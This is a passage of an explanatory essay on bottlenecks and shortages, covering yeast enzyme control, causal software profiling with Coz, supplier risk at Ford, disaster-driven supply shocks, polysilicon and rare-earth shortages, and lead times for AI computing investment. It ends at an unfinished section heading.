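Yeast turns sugar into alcohol through a chain of chemical reactions, each driven by an enzyme. According to *The impact of metabolism on the adaptation of organisms to environmental change*, biologists originally believed that one enzyme, phosphofructokinase, set the pace of the part of the chain that breaks down sugar. This was reasonable because the enzyme's reaction normally runs in only one direction, and many substances in the cell raise or lower its activity. *The return of metabolism* (Grüning, Agostini and colleagues, 2025) still calls it "a key controlling step". But a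 cell may be able to slow the chain by turning an enzyme down even if adding more of that enzyme would not speed the chain up.

Researchers tested the idea by putting many extra copies of enzyme genes into yeast. They did this for eight enzymes, including phosphofructokinase. The enzymes' activity rose to between 3.7 and 13.9 times the normal level, but the yeast made alcohol no faster. Raising the activity of some enzymes in pairs didn't help either.

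*Effect of the cancer specific shorter form of human 6-phosphofructo-1-kinase* describes this experiment and later attempts that also failed to produce a lasting increase. In one of them, researchers used pulses of glucose to raise the cells' demand for energy, and yeast with extra enzymes from the later part of the chain then fermented faster for 15 minutes. This suggests, though it doesn't prove, that the yeast had been limited partly by demand, which would not appear on a list of enzymes.

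The answer can also change with the cell's surroundings. Davies and Brindle (1992), in *Effects of overexpression of phosphofructokinase on glycolysis in the yeast Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, found that extra phosphofructokinase sped up the breakdown of sugar only when oxygen was present, and then to the rate that yeast reaches without oxygen. The cells also responded by making less of a substance that activates the enzyme. Much of the extra phosphofructokinase may therefore have been working below its full capacity, so the experiment can't show exactly what it would have done at full capacity.

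Biologists developed metabolic control analysis partly to get away from the search for one slow step. They define each enzyme's control coefficient as the percentage change in the flow through the whole chain of reactions when that enzyme's activity rises by 1%. *Structural Control of Metabolic Flux* explains that the coefficients for a given flow add up to 1. If one enzyme were a perfect bottleneck, its coefficient would be 1 and all the others would be 0. If ten enzymes shared control equally, each would have a coefficient of 0.1.

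The control coefficient describes the effect of small changes. In the simplest model of a chain, each step adds its own resistance to the flow, and Amdahl's formula gives the effect of a large change if the control coefficient replaces the share of time. In that model, if an enzyme's coefficient is 0.1, a tenfold increase in the enzyme raises the flow by only about 10%, which might be hard to detect in a living cell.

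When several steps share control, it may be possible to speed up a chain even if changing each step separately has failed. In *A strategy for increasing an in vivo flux by genetic manipulations*, Niederberger, Prasad and colleagues (1992) studied the five enzymes with which yeast makes tryptophan, one of the building blocks of proteins. Lowering or raising the number of gene copies for any one enzyme had little effect, so an experimenter who tested them one by one might conclude that none of them mattered. But when the researchers raised all five together, the yeast made substantially more tryptophan. If each enzyme had a coefficient of 0.2, the simple model would predict an 11% gain from doubling any one of them and a doubling of output from doubling all five.

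Control over the rate of a process can also shift from one step to another. *Beyond Correlation* reports that in metabolism, several enzymes usually share control, and their shares depend on the state of the system. *Selection on metabolic pathway function in the presence of mutation-selection-drift balance* argues from evolutionary models that a step in a chain can become rate-limiting but not stay so as the organism evolves. A correct measurement today may therefore not identify the step that will matter later.

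### Finding the slow part of a program

Software ought to be an easier case, because programmers can read every line of a program and run it as often as they like. They usually look for slow code with a profiler, which measures how much time the program spends in each part.

The time a program spends in one part can be a poor guide to how much speeding up that part would help. *Coz* (Curtsinger and Berger, 2015) gives the example of a program that runs two functions at the same time, one for about 6.7 seconds and the other for about 6.4. An ordinary profiler attributes 55% of the running time to the longer function. But deleting that function would make the program only 4.5% faster, because the program would still have to wait for the shorter one, and speeding up only the shorter one would not make the program any faster.

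Their tool, Coz, estimates how much time a program would save if a given line of code ran faster, without anyone having to speed it up first. Whenever that line runs, Coz briefly pauses all other code running at the same time, which makes the line faster relative to the rest of the program. Subtracting the pauses from the total running time gives the time the program would have taken if the line had been faster. Coz repeats this for many lines and sizes of speedup, choosing both at random because a line that has no effect while the program is starting up may become important later. In the example with two functions, its predictions were within 0.5% of the true results.

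Curtsinger and Berger then used Coz on real programs. In the database software SQLite, it identified three small functions that took up 0.15% of the running time according to an ordinary profiler, so Amdahl's law would limit the gain from speeding them up to about 0.15%. The program called these functions indirectly, which took longer than the little work they did. Changing seven of the program's more than 92,000 lines to call them directly cut the running time of a demanding test by 25.6%. Amdahl's law fails here because several parts of the program were running at once and could delay each other.

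The bottleneck in ferret, an image-search program, was how it divided its threads, which work in parallel. It split 64 of them equally among four stages, but Coz showed that one stage, feature extraction, had far more than it needed. Curtsinger and Berger left that stage one thread and gave the rest to the other stages, which cut the running time by 21%. They needed three rounds of measurement and adjustment to find this division. An ordinary profiler's output hardly changed despite the speedup.

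Knowing where a problem is does not always reveal its cause. In a file-compression program, the profiler Coz pointed to the code that searches a large table, where too many entries were piling up in the same places. Enlarging the table, the obvious remedy, had no effect because the program's formula for placing entries used only 2.3% of the slots. A better formula used 82% and cut the running time by 9%. A graduate student new to the program did all this work in two hours.

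Speeding up some lines would have made a program slower, because the faster code would have interfered more with the code that was limiting the program's speed. Curtsinger and Berger fixed this kind of conflict in three programs and cut those programs' running times by 9%, 38% and 68%.

The tool's inventors reported these results for programs they chose, and the SQLite test was artificial. In two of the eight programs they improved, an ordinary profiler also pointed to the change they made. Still, their predictions matched the actual gains wherever they could compare the two, which they did by running the same program on the same task before and after each change. Similar experiments aren't possible for AI as a whole, since nobody can pause the chip factories for a week to measure how much a faster supply of electricity would help.

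## How cheap and distant parts stop whole systems

So far, the manager of the pump factory has known everything she needs: motors, castings and test slots. Real manufacturers often don't know everything their products depend on. A motor contains bearings, and the bearings need grease. The manager buys only the motor, so she would notice a grease shortage only as a late motor delivery, weeks after the shortage began.

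A supplier's tier is its distance from the final producer. The motor maker sells directly to the factory, so it is in tier 1, the bearing maker is in tier 2, and the grease maker is in tier 3. *Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain* (Simchi-Levi, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) describes a three-year project to find the suppliers whose disruption could hurt Ford Motor Company most. Ford had up to 10 tiers between itself and its raw materials. Tier 1 alone included 1,400 companies at 4,400 sites, and the tiers beyond it included hundreds of thousands more suppliers. Ford knew much less about those, partly because car-parts suppliers have long been reluctant to tell manufacturers whom they buy from. In 2011, floods in Thailand disrupted one of Ford's tier 2 suppliers, and Ford had to idle worldwide production of one of its most profitable product lines.

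### Two suppliers with one source

Buying from two suppliers protects a factory only if they don't fail together. Suppose a factory manager signs contracts with two motor makers, each with a 10% chance of stopping in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance that both stop is 1%. But if both makers buy magnets from the same plant, and both stop only when that plant does, the chance is 10%, the same as with one supplier. The manager can't tell this from either contract.

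Shared causes of failure made the factory's output more reliable in the earlier example of ten parts on one ship, but they make output less reliable when one part is meant to back up another.

Competing companies can share most of their suppliers. In December 2008, with the American car industry close to collapse, Ford's chief executive, Alan Mulally, told a Senate committee that the failure of Ford's domestic competitors would threaten Ford too. He put the overlap between their supplier networks at 80%. *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks* (Barrot and Sauvagnat, 2016) quotes his testimony.

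Cheap parts are especially likely to come from only a few suppliers. Simchi-Levi and colleagues point out that when a part sells in large volumes at a low margin, a few manufacturers with lower costs and better quality tend to take over the market. Car makers also have no common standard for electronic components, so each component has few suppliers. If one of those suppliers stops, its customers may all turn to the same backup and overload it.

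### What Ford would lose

Ford's managers estimated that an ordinary risk analysis of every tier 1 site would take two or three years and be out of date by the end. It would also require estimating the chance of each flood, fire and strike. The researchers instead asked what Ford would lose if a site stopped for any reason.

They gave each site a time to recover, the time it would need to return to full operation after a disruption. Their computer model then shut down one site at a time for that long and searched for Ford's best response, such as moving stock between plants, buying from another supplier or idling the plants where idling would cost least. They counted the remaining loss as that site's impact.

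They also calculated each site's time to survive, which is how long Ford could keep going without loss if the site stopped. If the pump factory has three weeks of motors in stock, it loses nothing if its motor maker recovers in two weeks, but five weeks of output if recovery takes eight. Suppliers may be too optimistic about how fast they would recover, but this matters only if the actual recovery takes longer than the time to survive. If the time to survive is ten weeks and the supplier promises to recover in two, even a large error is harmless. Many of Ford's suppliers had a time to survive of less than a week.

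Of the 4,534 sites in the analysis, 2,773 could have shut down without any loss of vehicle production, while a shutdown at any of 408 others would have caused a very high loss. Ford's spending at a site did not correlate with the profit it would lose if the site stopped. Some of the largest potential losses came from cheap, standard parts, including a sensor that Ford's buyers had paid little attention to because it took up so little of their budget. Ford was also monitoring more than 400 sites whose loss would hardly have mattered.

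Losing expensive parts, such as seats and instrument panels, would also have stopped production. But a company that spends heavily with a supplier may be able to insist on a second factory in another region, which a company buying a few cheap sensors usually can't do.

These losses come from a simulation, and real ones could be larger because in the model Ford always finds the best response. Simchi-Levi and colleagues introduce the chart behind the finding about spending as a closer look at the sites with very high impact. If it leaves out most of the harmless sites, spending might predict losses somewhat better across all of Ford's suppliers than the chart suggests.

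### After real disasters

Barrot and Sauvagnat used natural disasters to test the same idea with actual losses. They studied 41 disasters in the United States between 1978 and 2013, each lasting less than 30 days and causing more than $1 billion of damage. Listed American companies have to name any customer that accounts for more than a tenth of their sales, and the researchers used these reports to link suppliers to about 2,000 customers. They excluded pairs with headquarters within 300 miles of each other, so that the same hurricane would be unlikely to hit both.

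When a disaster hit a supplier, its customers' annual sales growth fell by 2 to 3 percentage points, from an average of about 10%. The suppliers accounted for only about 2.5% of what the customers spent on producing their goods. For every dollar of sales the suppliers lost, the customers lost $2.40. Growth did not rise above normal afterwards, so the customers seem to have lost those sales for good.

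The damage depended on how hard the supplier was to replace. Customers' growth fell by 4 to 5 percentage points if the supplier was in an industry that makes differentiated goods, which buyers can't order from an exchange or a price list, but hardly changed if it made more standard goods. The pattern was the same, with a smaller gap, when research spending or patents were used to measure how specialised a supplier was.

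Barrot and Sauvagnat found no effect on a customer when a disaster hit a company that supplied it at some other time but not when the disaster struck. This suggests that disasters affected customers through their suppliers, rather than by reducing demand for everyone's products. Their data have gaps. They placed each supplier at its headquarters, although on average 40% of its employees worked elsewhere, and the data include small suppliers to big companies only if they depend heavily on one customer.

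The Japanese earthquake of March 2011 shows how far disruption can spread through supply chains. Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020), in *Supply Chain Disruptions*, used a credit agency's records of who buys from whom, covering about half of all Japanese companies. In the following year, sales growth fell by 3.8 percentage points among customers of companies in the disaster area, and by 2.8 points among those customers' own customers. A company two steps away lost about three-quarters as much growth as a direct customer, though it may never have heard of the damaged firm. Damaged companies also stopped buying, which reduced growth by 3.1 points among their suppliers and by 2.1 points among their suppliers' suppliers.

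The four worst-hit prefectures produced 4.6% of Japan's output, and their growth fell by 2.2 percentage points. That alone would cut national growth by about 0.1 points. Carvalho and colleagues estimate that national growth actually fell by 0.47 points, after averaging only 0.6% a year over the previous decade. When they remove the links between companies inside and outside the disaster area from their model, the loss falls to 0.21 points.

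The two studies differ on how easily companies can replace what they buy. The American losses are large enough to fit a model in which inputs from different suppliers are strong complements. In the Japanese estimates, the elasticity between such inputs is slightly above 1, which makes them weak substitutes, but bought-in inputs as a whole are complements to a company's own labour and equipment. Both studies could be right, since the average elasticity across all inputs can be above 1 even if a few are irreplaceable.

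### Hulten's theorem and large losses

Economists have a good reason to measure an input's importance by its sales. In 1978 Charles Hulten proved that, in an efficient economy, a small change in one producer's productivity changes total output in proportion to that producer's sales as a share of GDP. If an industry's sales equal 4% of GDP, a 1% fall in its productivity lowers output by 0.04%. This holds because buyers keep buying something until one more unit is worth no more than its price. The price therefore measures the value lost when a buyer has one unit less.

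An industry's sales don't show how much damage losing half its output would do. In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, Baqaee and Farhi (2019) compare electricity with the retailer Walmart, each of which has sales of roughly 4% of US GDP. By Hulten's theorem, the same small setback to either would do equal damage. But losing half the electricity supply would do more damage than losing half of Walmart's capacity, because Walmart's customers could shop elsewhere, while few businesses could replace half their electricity.

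The CES formula from the discussion of weak links gives a rough idea of the difference. Suppose an input makes up 4% of an economy's costs and everything else stays fixed. If σ is 0.5 and the supply of the input is A times its normal level, output is 1/(0.04/A + 0.96) times its normal level. The table compares the fall in output at three values of σ with the fall if the input's share of costs stayed at 4% however scarce it became.

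| Supply lost | Share stays at 4% | σ = 2 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| 50% | 2.7% | 2.3% | 3.8% | 11% |
| 90% | 8.8% | 5.4% | 26% | 78% |

Hulten's theorem works for a 1% loss of an input with a 4% share, whatever the elasticity of substitution, σ. But a 90% loss of that input can reduce the economy's output by a twentieth or by more than three-quarters, depending on σ. Someone who had observed only small changes in supply could not tell which to expect.

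Losing an input can also change output far more than gaining an unlimited supply of it. At σ = 0.5, an unlimited supply of this input would raise output by only about 4%, but losing all of it would reduce output to zero. Similarly, losing all software could be catastrophic even if, as Jones calculates, infinite software would make the United States only about 2% richer.

When an input with a σ below 1 becomes scarce, its price rises faster than its quantity falls, so its share of spending grows. Baqaee and Farhi correct Hulten's estimate for larger shocks by, in effect, averaging the input's share before and after the shock, whereas Hulten's theorem uses only the share before. For the oil shocks of the 1970s, this raises the estimated loss from 0.23% of world output to 0.61%, which implies that oil's share had roughly quadrupled. Forecasters can't observe the later share until the shortage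 has happened.

Complementarity occurs mostly between industries. Companies within an industry are more often substitutes, as Baqaee and Farhi note, so losing one company may do less harm than its sales suggest. If one of five foundries burns down, the other four can take some of its orders. A hidden shared supplier removes that protection. If all five foundries buy a resin from the same plant, a shutdown there stops the whole industry.

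### Covid-19 vaccines and their inputs

An input can also become scarce because demand for it grows, even when the plants that make it are undamaged, as happened with the inputs for Covid-19 vaccines. Bown and Bollyky (2021), in *How COVID-19 vaccine supply chains emerged in the midst of a pandemic*, found that dozens of lesser-known companies at nearly 100 sites helped make six of the vaccines.

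The last step in manufacturing a vaccine is to fill glass vials, close them with stoppers and pack them. Before that, another plant has to make the active substance and mix it with other ingredients. That plant needs filters, bioreactors (the vessels where the substance is made) and single-use plastic bags to line the bioreactors. Many vaccine developers hired contractors for these steps. For these developers, the contractor was in tier 1, the company that made its bags was in tier 2, and the bag maker's plastic supplier was in tier 3.

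Pfizer and BioNTech relied on fewer outside suppliers. At the end of 2020 they carried out every main production step at their own sites, according to *COVID vaccine supply chains evolved over time*, an article from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease research centre. The exception was lipids, the fatty molecules that enclose the vaccine's mRNA and carry it into cells. Avanti in Alabama and Croda in Britain supplied these.

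One type, called an ionizable lipid, was the main concern. *mRNA*, by the accounting and consulting firm BDO, explains that the vaccines' particles needed four ingredients. Three were easy to buy, but the fourth was custom-made and expensive, and few people knew how to make it. Before the pandemic, the particles were used in a drug for a rare genetic disease, and that drug needed far smaller quantities than vaccines for billions of people.

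A manufacturer with a tenth of the lipids it needs is in much the same position whether supply has fallen by 90% or its needs have grown tenfold. The disaster studies are therefore also relevant to fast-growing technologies, including data centres that need more transformers and switchgear. The main difference is how long the shortage lasts, because a damaged plant may need only repairs, while a tenfold rise in demand requires new plants.

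Early in 2020 the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, surveyed the world's vaccine factories. By June its main conclusion was that capacity was concentrated in India, Europe and North America, though it had no data for China. This showed governments where the factories were, but not whether they could get enough bags or lipids.

American officials did look further up the supply chain, paying input suppliers to expand before any vaccine had won approval. Bown and Bollyky found that they did this much more than other governments. They recognised that inputs could run short, but it is less clear whether they chose the right ones to subsidise. In August 2021, Bown and Bollyky still listed as an open question whether governments had failed to subsidise critical raw materials and equipment.

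BDO reports that suppliers and the US government's emergency powers prevented the feared lipid shortage, but that bioreactor bags then became scarce. Manufacturers had liked the bags partly because they were cheap and, at first, easier to get. BDO is a consulting firm and its account is short, so it is weak evidence that planners overlooked the bags while watching the lipids. The National Academies' *Globally Resilient Supply Chains for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza Vaccines* (2022) reports that many critical components were in short supply during the pandemic and gives the lipids as an example of what the vaccines needed in large amounts, so several inputs may have been scarce at once.

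### Most fragile parts never stop anything

A forecaster who picked a cheap part with only one maker and predicted that it would cause the next shortage would usually be wrong.

In Ford's data, stopping production at 61% of the sites would not have reduced the company's vehicle output. If each of the 408 sites where a stoppage would do the most harm has a 1% chance of a long stoppage in a given year, Ford should expect about four a year. Predicting which sites will stop is much harder, as with the ten parts that might arrive late.

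Real disasters also rarely hit any one company's suppliers. In Barrot and Sauvagnat's data, a company had a 1.4% chance in a given quarter that a major disaster would hit at least one of its reported suppliers, and many of those suppliers were replaceable.

Simchi-Levi and colleagues deliberately left probabilities out of their first step. Ford wanted to know which sites to protect, and the size of the potential loss is a sensible starting point for that decision. A forecaster also has to know how likely the loss is, and a fragile part may be well protected because its fragility is well known. Ford's analysis found that some suppliers had a very long time to survive, possibly because Ford held more stock than it needed.

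For a growing technology, suppliers' spare capacity probably matters more than their number. Suppose only one company in the world makes the pump factory's gaskets, but it uses a third of its capacity, while the five foundries that make the castings are all running at full capacity. If orders for pumps doubled next year and nothing broke down, castings would run short first, even though a list of single-source parts would include the gaskets and not the castings.

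## How shortages ease, move or persist

If the pump factory's orders double while its five foundries are full, the price of castings rises. Within weeks, customers who can wait put off buying pumps. Within months, the manager is paying a machinist to salvage castings she used to scrap. A year later, her engineers have designed a pump with a lighter casting, and a year after that, one of the foundries opens a second furnace. By then, the higher price may also have led another company to sell a moulded plastic part that does the same job. The forecast of a casting shortage was right, but it will seem wrong to anyone who checks three years later and finds that castings are cheap.

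These responses take different amounts of time, and some are too small to matter. How long a shortage lasts depends on how soon a large enough response arrives.

### Solar silicon, 2003 to 2010

Most solar panels contain polysilicon, a very pure form of silicon that chipmakers also use. In January 2004 Germany raised the price it guaranteed for solar electricity. Solar installations there more than quadrupled that year, while chipmakers' demand for silicon wafers rose by 23%. Bernreuter Research's *Polysilicon Price Trend* (2025) gives the growth in solar installations worldwide and the average polysilicon price on the spot market, where companies buy without a long-term contract.

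| Year | Average spot price per kg | Growth in solar installations |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | $28 | not given |
| 2004 | $45 | 90% |
| 2005 | $115 | 35% |
| 2006 | $250 | 19% |
| 2007 | $330 | 62% |
| 2008 | $360 | 116% |
| 2009 | $80 | 25% |
| 2010 | $60 | 158% |

The panel makers were not worried at first, because silicon accounted for only about 13% of a panel's price in 2003 and 17% in 2004, and they assumed that the silicon makers would expand. But the silicon makers had invested heavily just before a downturn in the chip industry in 1998, and would not do so again without long-term contracts and advance payments. Wacker, the second-largest silicon maker, announced its first such contracts in April 2005, when the spot price had already reached $80. By then the shortage had lasted more than a year, and new capacity took another 18 to 24 months from that point.

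Meanwhile, in 2005, manufacturers cut their wafers thinner and reduced the silicon in each watt of panel from 13 grams to 10. The same amount of silicon therefore made 30% more panels, in a year when the market grew by 35%. Thinner wafers could explain most of that growth, although companies were also using up all the silicon stocks they could find.

Substitutes came later. In 2006 Dow Corning offered a cheaper, less pure silicon, but recommended that it make up only 10% of customers' mix. In 2007 panel makers bought 1,500 tonnes more scrap from the chip industry than the year before, enough for about 150 megawatts of panels at 10 grams a watt. Output of thin-film panels, which need no crystalline silicon, more than doubled. Bernreuter Research considers this the main reason growth recovered.

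Knowledge at Wharton quotes the head of Trina Solar, a Chinese panel maker, as saying that polysilicon supply during the shortage met only 20% to 30% of what manufacturers wanted. That is hard to reconcile with a market that grew every year. Manufacturers probably wanted silicon for many panels that they could not have sold for enough to cover the silicon's cost.

The spot price peaked at $475 in the spring of 2008. In April, Trina cancelled its own polysilicon plant because suppliers were offering it better contracts. The price began to fall in May as new plants opened, and reached about $375 in August. In September the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed and a generous Spanish subsidy ended. Spain had installed 2.5 gigawatts that year, but its new scheme would support only 0.5 gigawatts a year. The price fell to $165 by December and $55 by July 2009, 88% below its peak (Bernreuter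 2023, *The crash of the polysilicon price was merely a matter of time*).

New supply was probably the main reason the shortage ended, since the price started falling before demand weakened. Thinner wafers and thin film did most to limit the damage while it lasted. Anyone who had counted the plants under construction could have predicted the end. The research firm iSuppli did so in 2008, according to Greentech Media's *Polysilicon Prices Head for a Steep Fall*. It expected supply to double in 2009 while demand grew by 34%, and thought the price might fall as low as $200 that year and $100 by 2010. It was right that the price would fall but underestimated how far, as the average was $80 in 2009 and $60 in 2010.

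The end of the shortage hurt companies that had helped to ease it. Bécancour, a Canadian maker of the less pure silicon, sold two tonnes in the last quarter of 2009 and then stopped production. For panel makers, the bottleneck had moved, and Knowledge at Wharton describes tight credit as their new main concern.

### Rare earths and directed invention

Building a silicon plant takes about two years, but the supply of some inputs takes much longer to respond to a shortage. Manufacturers use rare earths, which are 17 metals, in magnets, catalysts and lasers, often in tiny amounts. In 2009 China mined 98% of the world's supply. In July 2010 it cut its export quota for the second half of the year by 72%, and in September, during a territorial dispute, it reportedly stopped shipments to Japan. Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025), in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, report that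 prices rose by a factor of 10 for some of the metals and 45 for others.

New mines did little to help. The Mountain Pass mine in California reopened in 2015 and soon closed again when its owner went bankrupt. A processing plant in Malaysia that had government approval in 2007 did not begin production until 2013. Companies that held stocks kept them because they feared they could not replace them. Rare earths are also by-products that are mixed together in the same ores and hard to separate, so a high price for one does not quickly increase its supply.

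Users responded instead with directed invention, research that a high price steers towards saving the scarce input. Toyota, Honda, Hitachi and others announced work on products with less rare earth or none. Outside China, patents for using rare earths more efficiently or replacing them rose faster than patents in general. The industries that depended most on rare earths then increased their exports faster than other industries in the same countries. An industry one standard deviation more exposed than average gained an extra 0.35 percentage points of export growth a year. Alfaro and colleagues used GPT-4 to select and classify the patents, so the count depends partly on the model's classifications.

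Alfaro and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between rare earths and labour is well below 1 in many industries, meaning that one is a poor substitute for the other. This makes a shortage more harmful, but it also makes inventing a way around the shortage more profitable, because the scarce input takes up more of its users' costs. In their model, countries outside China lose a lot of income if technology stays fixed and almost none if it can adapt.

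Invention was only one reason prices fell. Alfaro and colleagues attribute most of the supply-side effect to China, which relaxed its restrictions and ended its quotas in 2015 after losing a case at the World Trade Organization. But prices peaked in 2011, years before the quotas ended, so something else probably started the decline. Buyers may have calmed down. *Rare earth export restrictions, price spikes and the risks of demand destruction* lists speculation and panic buying among the reasons dysprosium oxide rose from $91 a kilogram in January 2009 to $2,377 in August 2011. *Market Structure and Economic Sanctions* argues that market adjustments kept the cost to Japan low. But the dependence on China remained, and in April 2025 China again restricted exports, this time of six rare earths.

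### Lead times and the fear of a glut

A shortage can also last for years without any embargo, if demand grows quickly and capacity takes a long time to build.

Suppose demand doubles every year and a new plant takes three years to build. When a plant ordered today opens, demand will be eight times what it is now. A planner who expects demand to grow by 60% a year, which would be remarkable in most industries, orders enough capacity for 4.1 times today's demand, about half of what will be needed. If she orders again every year based on the latest sales but still expects 60% growth, she will be short by about half every year. With a lead time of one year, the same mistake would leave her only 20% short.

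The opposite mistake is just as large. If she plans for doubling and demand grows by 60%, she ends up with almost twice the capacity she needs. Building too much costs her more than building too little, though. A supplier with too little capacity sells everything it makes at a high price, while one with too much has to pay for idle plants. An unsure supplier therefore tends to build too little, which is reasonable for the supplier but prolongs the shortage for its customers.

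Long lead times also tend to turn shortages into gluts. Bernreuter explains in *Why the pork cycle has returned to the polysilicon market* that a company can't stop a half-built plant without losing a lot of money, so new plants keep opening after the price has started to fall. Nobody then invests until the price recovers, and by then the next shortage has begun. From 1981 to 2004, the contract price of polysilicon took seven or eight years to fall from peak to trough and about as long to climb back.

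After 2008 the price fell for twelve years, reaching $6.75 in June 2020. No new capacity opened that year, demand then picked up, and by August 2022 the price had risen to $39. So many companies responded that pv magazine (2024) expected worldwide capacity of about 4.8 million tonnes by 2026, when even an optimistic forecast put demand at only 2.75 million.

### When orders overstate demand

Suppliers have another reason for caution, because their orders can exaggerate changes in final demand. Managers at Procter & Gamble noticed that shops sold Pampers nappies at a fairly steady rate, while distributors' orders varied much more and the company's own orders for materials varied more still. They called this growing variation up the supply chain the bullwhip effect. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* describes the same pattern in Hewlett-Packard's printers.

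Orders can swing much more than sales even if everyone behaves sensibly. Suppose a shop sells 100 pumps a week and keeps two weeks' sales in stock, and its wholesaler keeps two weeks of the shop's orders in stock. Sales rise to 110 a week and stay there. The shop orders 130 pumps, 110 to replace those it sold and 20 to build up its stock. The wholesaler replaces those 130 and adds 60 to its own stock, so it orders 190 from the factory. A week later the shop orders only 110. The wholesaler now needs 40 fewer pumps in stock, so it orders 70. Sales have risen by 10%, but orders to the factory have gone from 100 to 190 and then to 70.

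Shortages make the distortion worse. When a supplier rations its product, customers may exaggerate their orders to get a bigger share, as MIT Sloan Management Review explains. A pump manager who needs 100 castings and expects to receive half of what she orders will order 200. Or she may order 100 from each of three foundries and cancel two of the orders later. Each order looks real to the foundry that receives it, but together they add up to three times her actual demand. *Behavioral Causes of Demand Amplification in Supply* cites a 1924 description of retailers over-ordering in this way.

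During the Covid-19 pandemic, companies that feared shortages tried to build up their stocks. Rees and Rungcharoenkitkul conclude in *Bottlenecks*, a Bank for International Settlements (BIS) bulletin, that this made the original disruption worse, and that the problem was particularly severe among suppliers of inputs that many industries use. In September 2022, the BIS reported that shortages were easing but still significant by historical standards, notably in concentrated industries such as semiconductors (BIS 2022).

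Suppliers who know about this problem may discount the orders they receive. *¿Burbuja de pedidos en RAM?* (La Opinión, 2026), citing Nikkei Asia, reports that the three big makers of computer memory have begun to ask customers who the end user is and whether the demand is genuine. Electricity networks face a similar problem. *The AI infrastructure paradox* (Forss, 2026) reports that applications to connect to the British grid rose from 41 to 125 gigawatts, and that the regulator has proposed fees to make applicants show commitment. Suppliers who treat every order as real may build far too much, but if they assume that half the orders are false and those orders turn out to be real, the shortage lasts at least until they can add more capacity.

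### Epoch AI's argument about lead times

An Epoch AI essay, using figures from mid-2025, applies the lead-time problem to AI companies' spending on computing power. It argues that the returns are uncertain, and that a thousandfold increase in spending at once would be ruinous if they proved disappointing. Investors are therefore more likely to increase spending about tenfold at a time and see what each step earns before deciding on the next. Each step also takes longer to build than the last, because bigger purchases run into constraints that take longer to ease.

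| Main constraint | Investment by one AI company | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting processors | under $30 million | about zero |
| Buying processors | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
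| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

In the table, lead time grows by roughly a year for each tenfold rise in investment. OpenAI had about $15 billion of computing equipment, and that amount was growing by a factor of 2.2 a year. At that rate, it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030. With longer lead times, Epoch AI estimates it would reach that level in about 2035.

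The five-year delay is less certain than the figures in the table. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes fewer than two tenfold steps, so an extra year per step would by itself add only about two years. Epoch AI gets a longer delay by letting the waits accumulate, but describes that adjustment only in words. It also concedes that each step might add four months instead of eight, although its headline estimate is a year.

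The argument is about a company's total stock of computing power. Epoch AI thought training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if companies gave them a larger share of that stock. It also said the slowdown could be smaller if investors learned to judge returns from better pre-deployment tests of AI systems, or if companies applied for permits before they had funding. The slowdown could also be larger, because the essay leaves out some possible constraints, such as the time it takes to train enough workers.

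Companies can build data centres faster than the lead times in the table suggest. In the best-known example, Elon Musk's company xAI took 122 days to build Colossus, a data centre for more than 100,000 Nvidia processors. One to two years is more typical. But xAI bought processors that existing factories were already making, so its speed is weak evidence of how fast anyone could build a new chip factory. Even the equipment for upgrading an existing factory takes 12 to 18 months to arrive. Other projects take longer than the table suggests. Meta expected its Hyperion data centre to take four or five years.

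### Short shortages and long ones

High prices end a shortage faster when buyers can wait or go without. A customer who wants a second garden pump, for example, may wait a year. Other buyers can't or won't do either. Ferreira (2026), in *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%*, reports that financial companies kept buying AI servers even after manufacturers raised prices on contracts already signed.

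The table lists features that seem to separate short shortages from long ones. It is based on a handful of cases, and the features of a single shortage can point to different outcomes. Rare earths had almost every feature in the right-hand column, yet much of the harm to their users was smaller than one would expect from the prices.

| Feature | Tends to be short | Tends to last |
|---|---|---|
| Time to add capacity | Short compared with the time in which demand doubles | Several doublings long |
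| Room to use less | Makers can thin or recycle the material | The product already uses very little |
| Substitutes | Another design already works, as thin film did | No other material does the job |
| Suppliers' confidence | Buyers pay in advance | Suppliers remember a glut or distrust their orders |
| Source of the limit | Too few plants | A quota or permit that only a government can change |
| Production | The input has its own plants | It is a by-product |
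| Buyers | Many can wait | Most will pay almost any price |

A forecaster can check most of these before a shortage begins. Suppliers' confidence is harder to judge, because it depends partly on what forecasters tell them.

### When people believe the forecast

A forecast of a shortage can change how much people buy and build. In February 2016, the American polysilicon maker REC Silicon announced that it would temporarily close a plant. In April, news reports of a Chinese customs investigation into smuggling added to fears of a shortage. Buyers began to hoard, and within three months the Chinese spot price rose by more than a third to $18.20, even though polysilicon production was also rising significantly. The rally ended around the time REC announced that it would reopen the plant. Bernreuter Research attributes much of the episode to buyers who feared a shortage and so helped to cause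 one.

A forecast of a glut can turn out wrong because producers heed it and build less. In March 2022 a Chinese industry association warned polysilicon makers that they were building too much. They kept building, and by June 2023, Bernreuter reports, the average world price had fallen below $10 a kilogram, with ten companies still about to open new plants. The warning came true because the companies ignored it. If they had cancelled enough plants, the price might have held up and the association would have looked alarmist.

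So a forecaster's record depends partly on who acts on her forecasts. Suppose she tells the five foundries that the pump industry will be short of 50 castings a week in two years, and her figures are correct. If nobody believes her, the shortage arrives and she was right. If one foundry adds capacity for 50 a week, there is no shortage and she seems to have been wrong. If all five do, her forecast leads to a surplus of 200 a week. She could instead forecast what will happen if no foundry expands, but once one does, nobody can check whether she was right.

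## How past forecasts of technological limits turned out

Some forecasters extend a technology's past trend, while others name an obstacle and predict that progress will stop there. Extending trends has worked well for predicting the cost of things that factories already make in large numbers. It has worked less well for predicting how much people will build, and forecasts based on a named obstacle have sometimes been more accurate for that.

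### Oil, metals and training text

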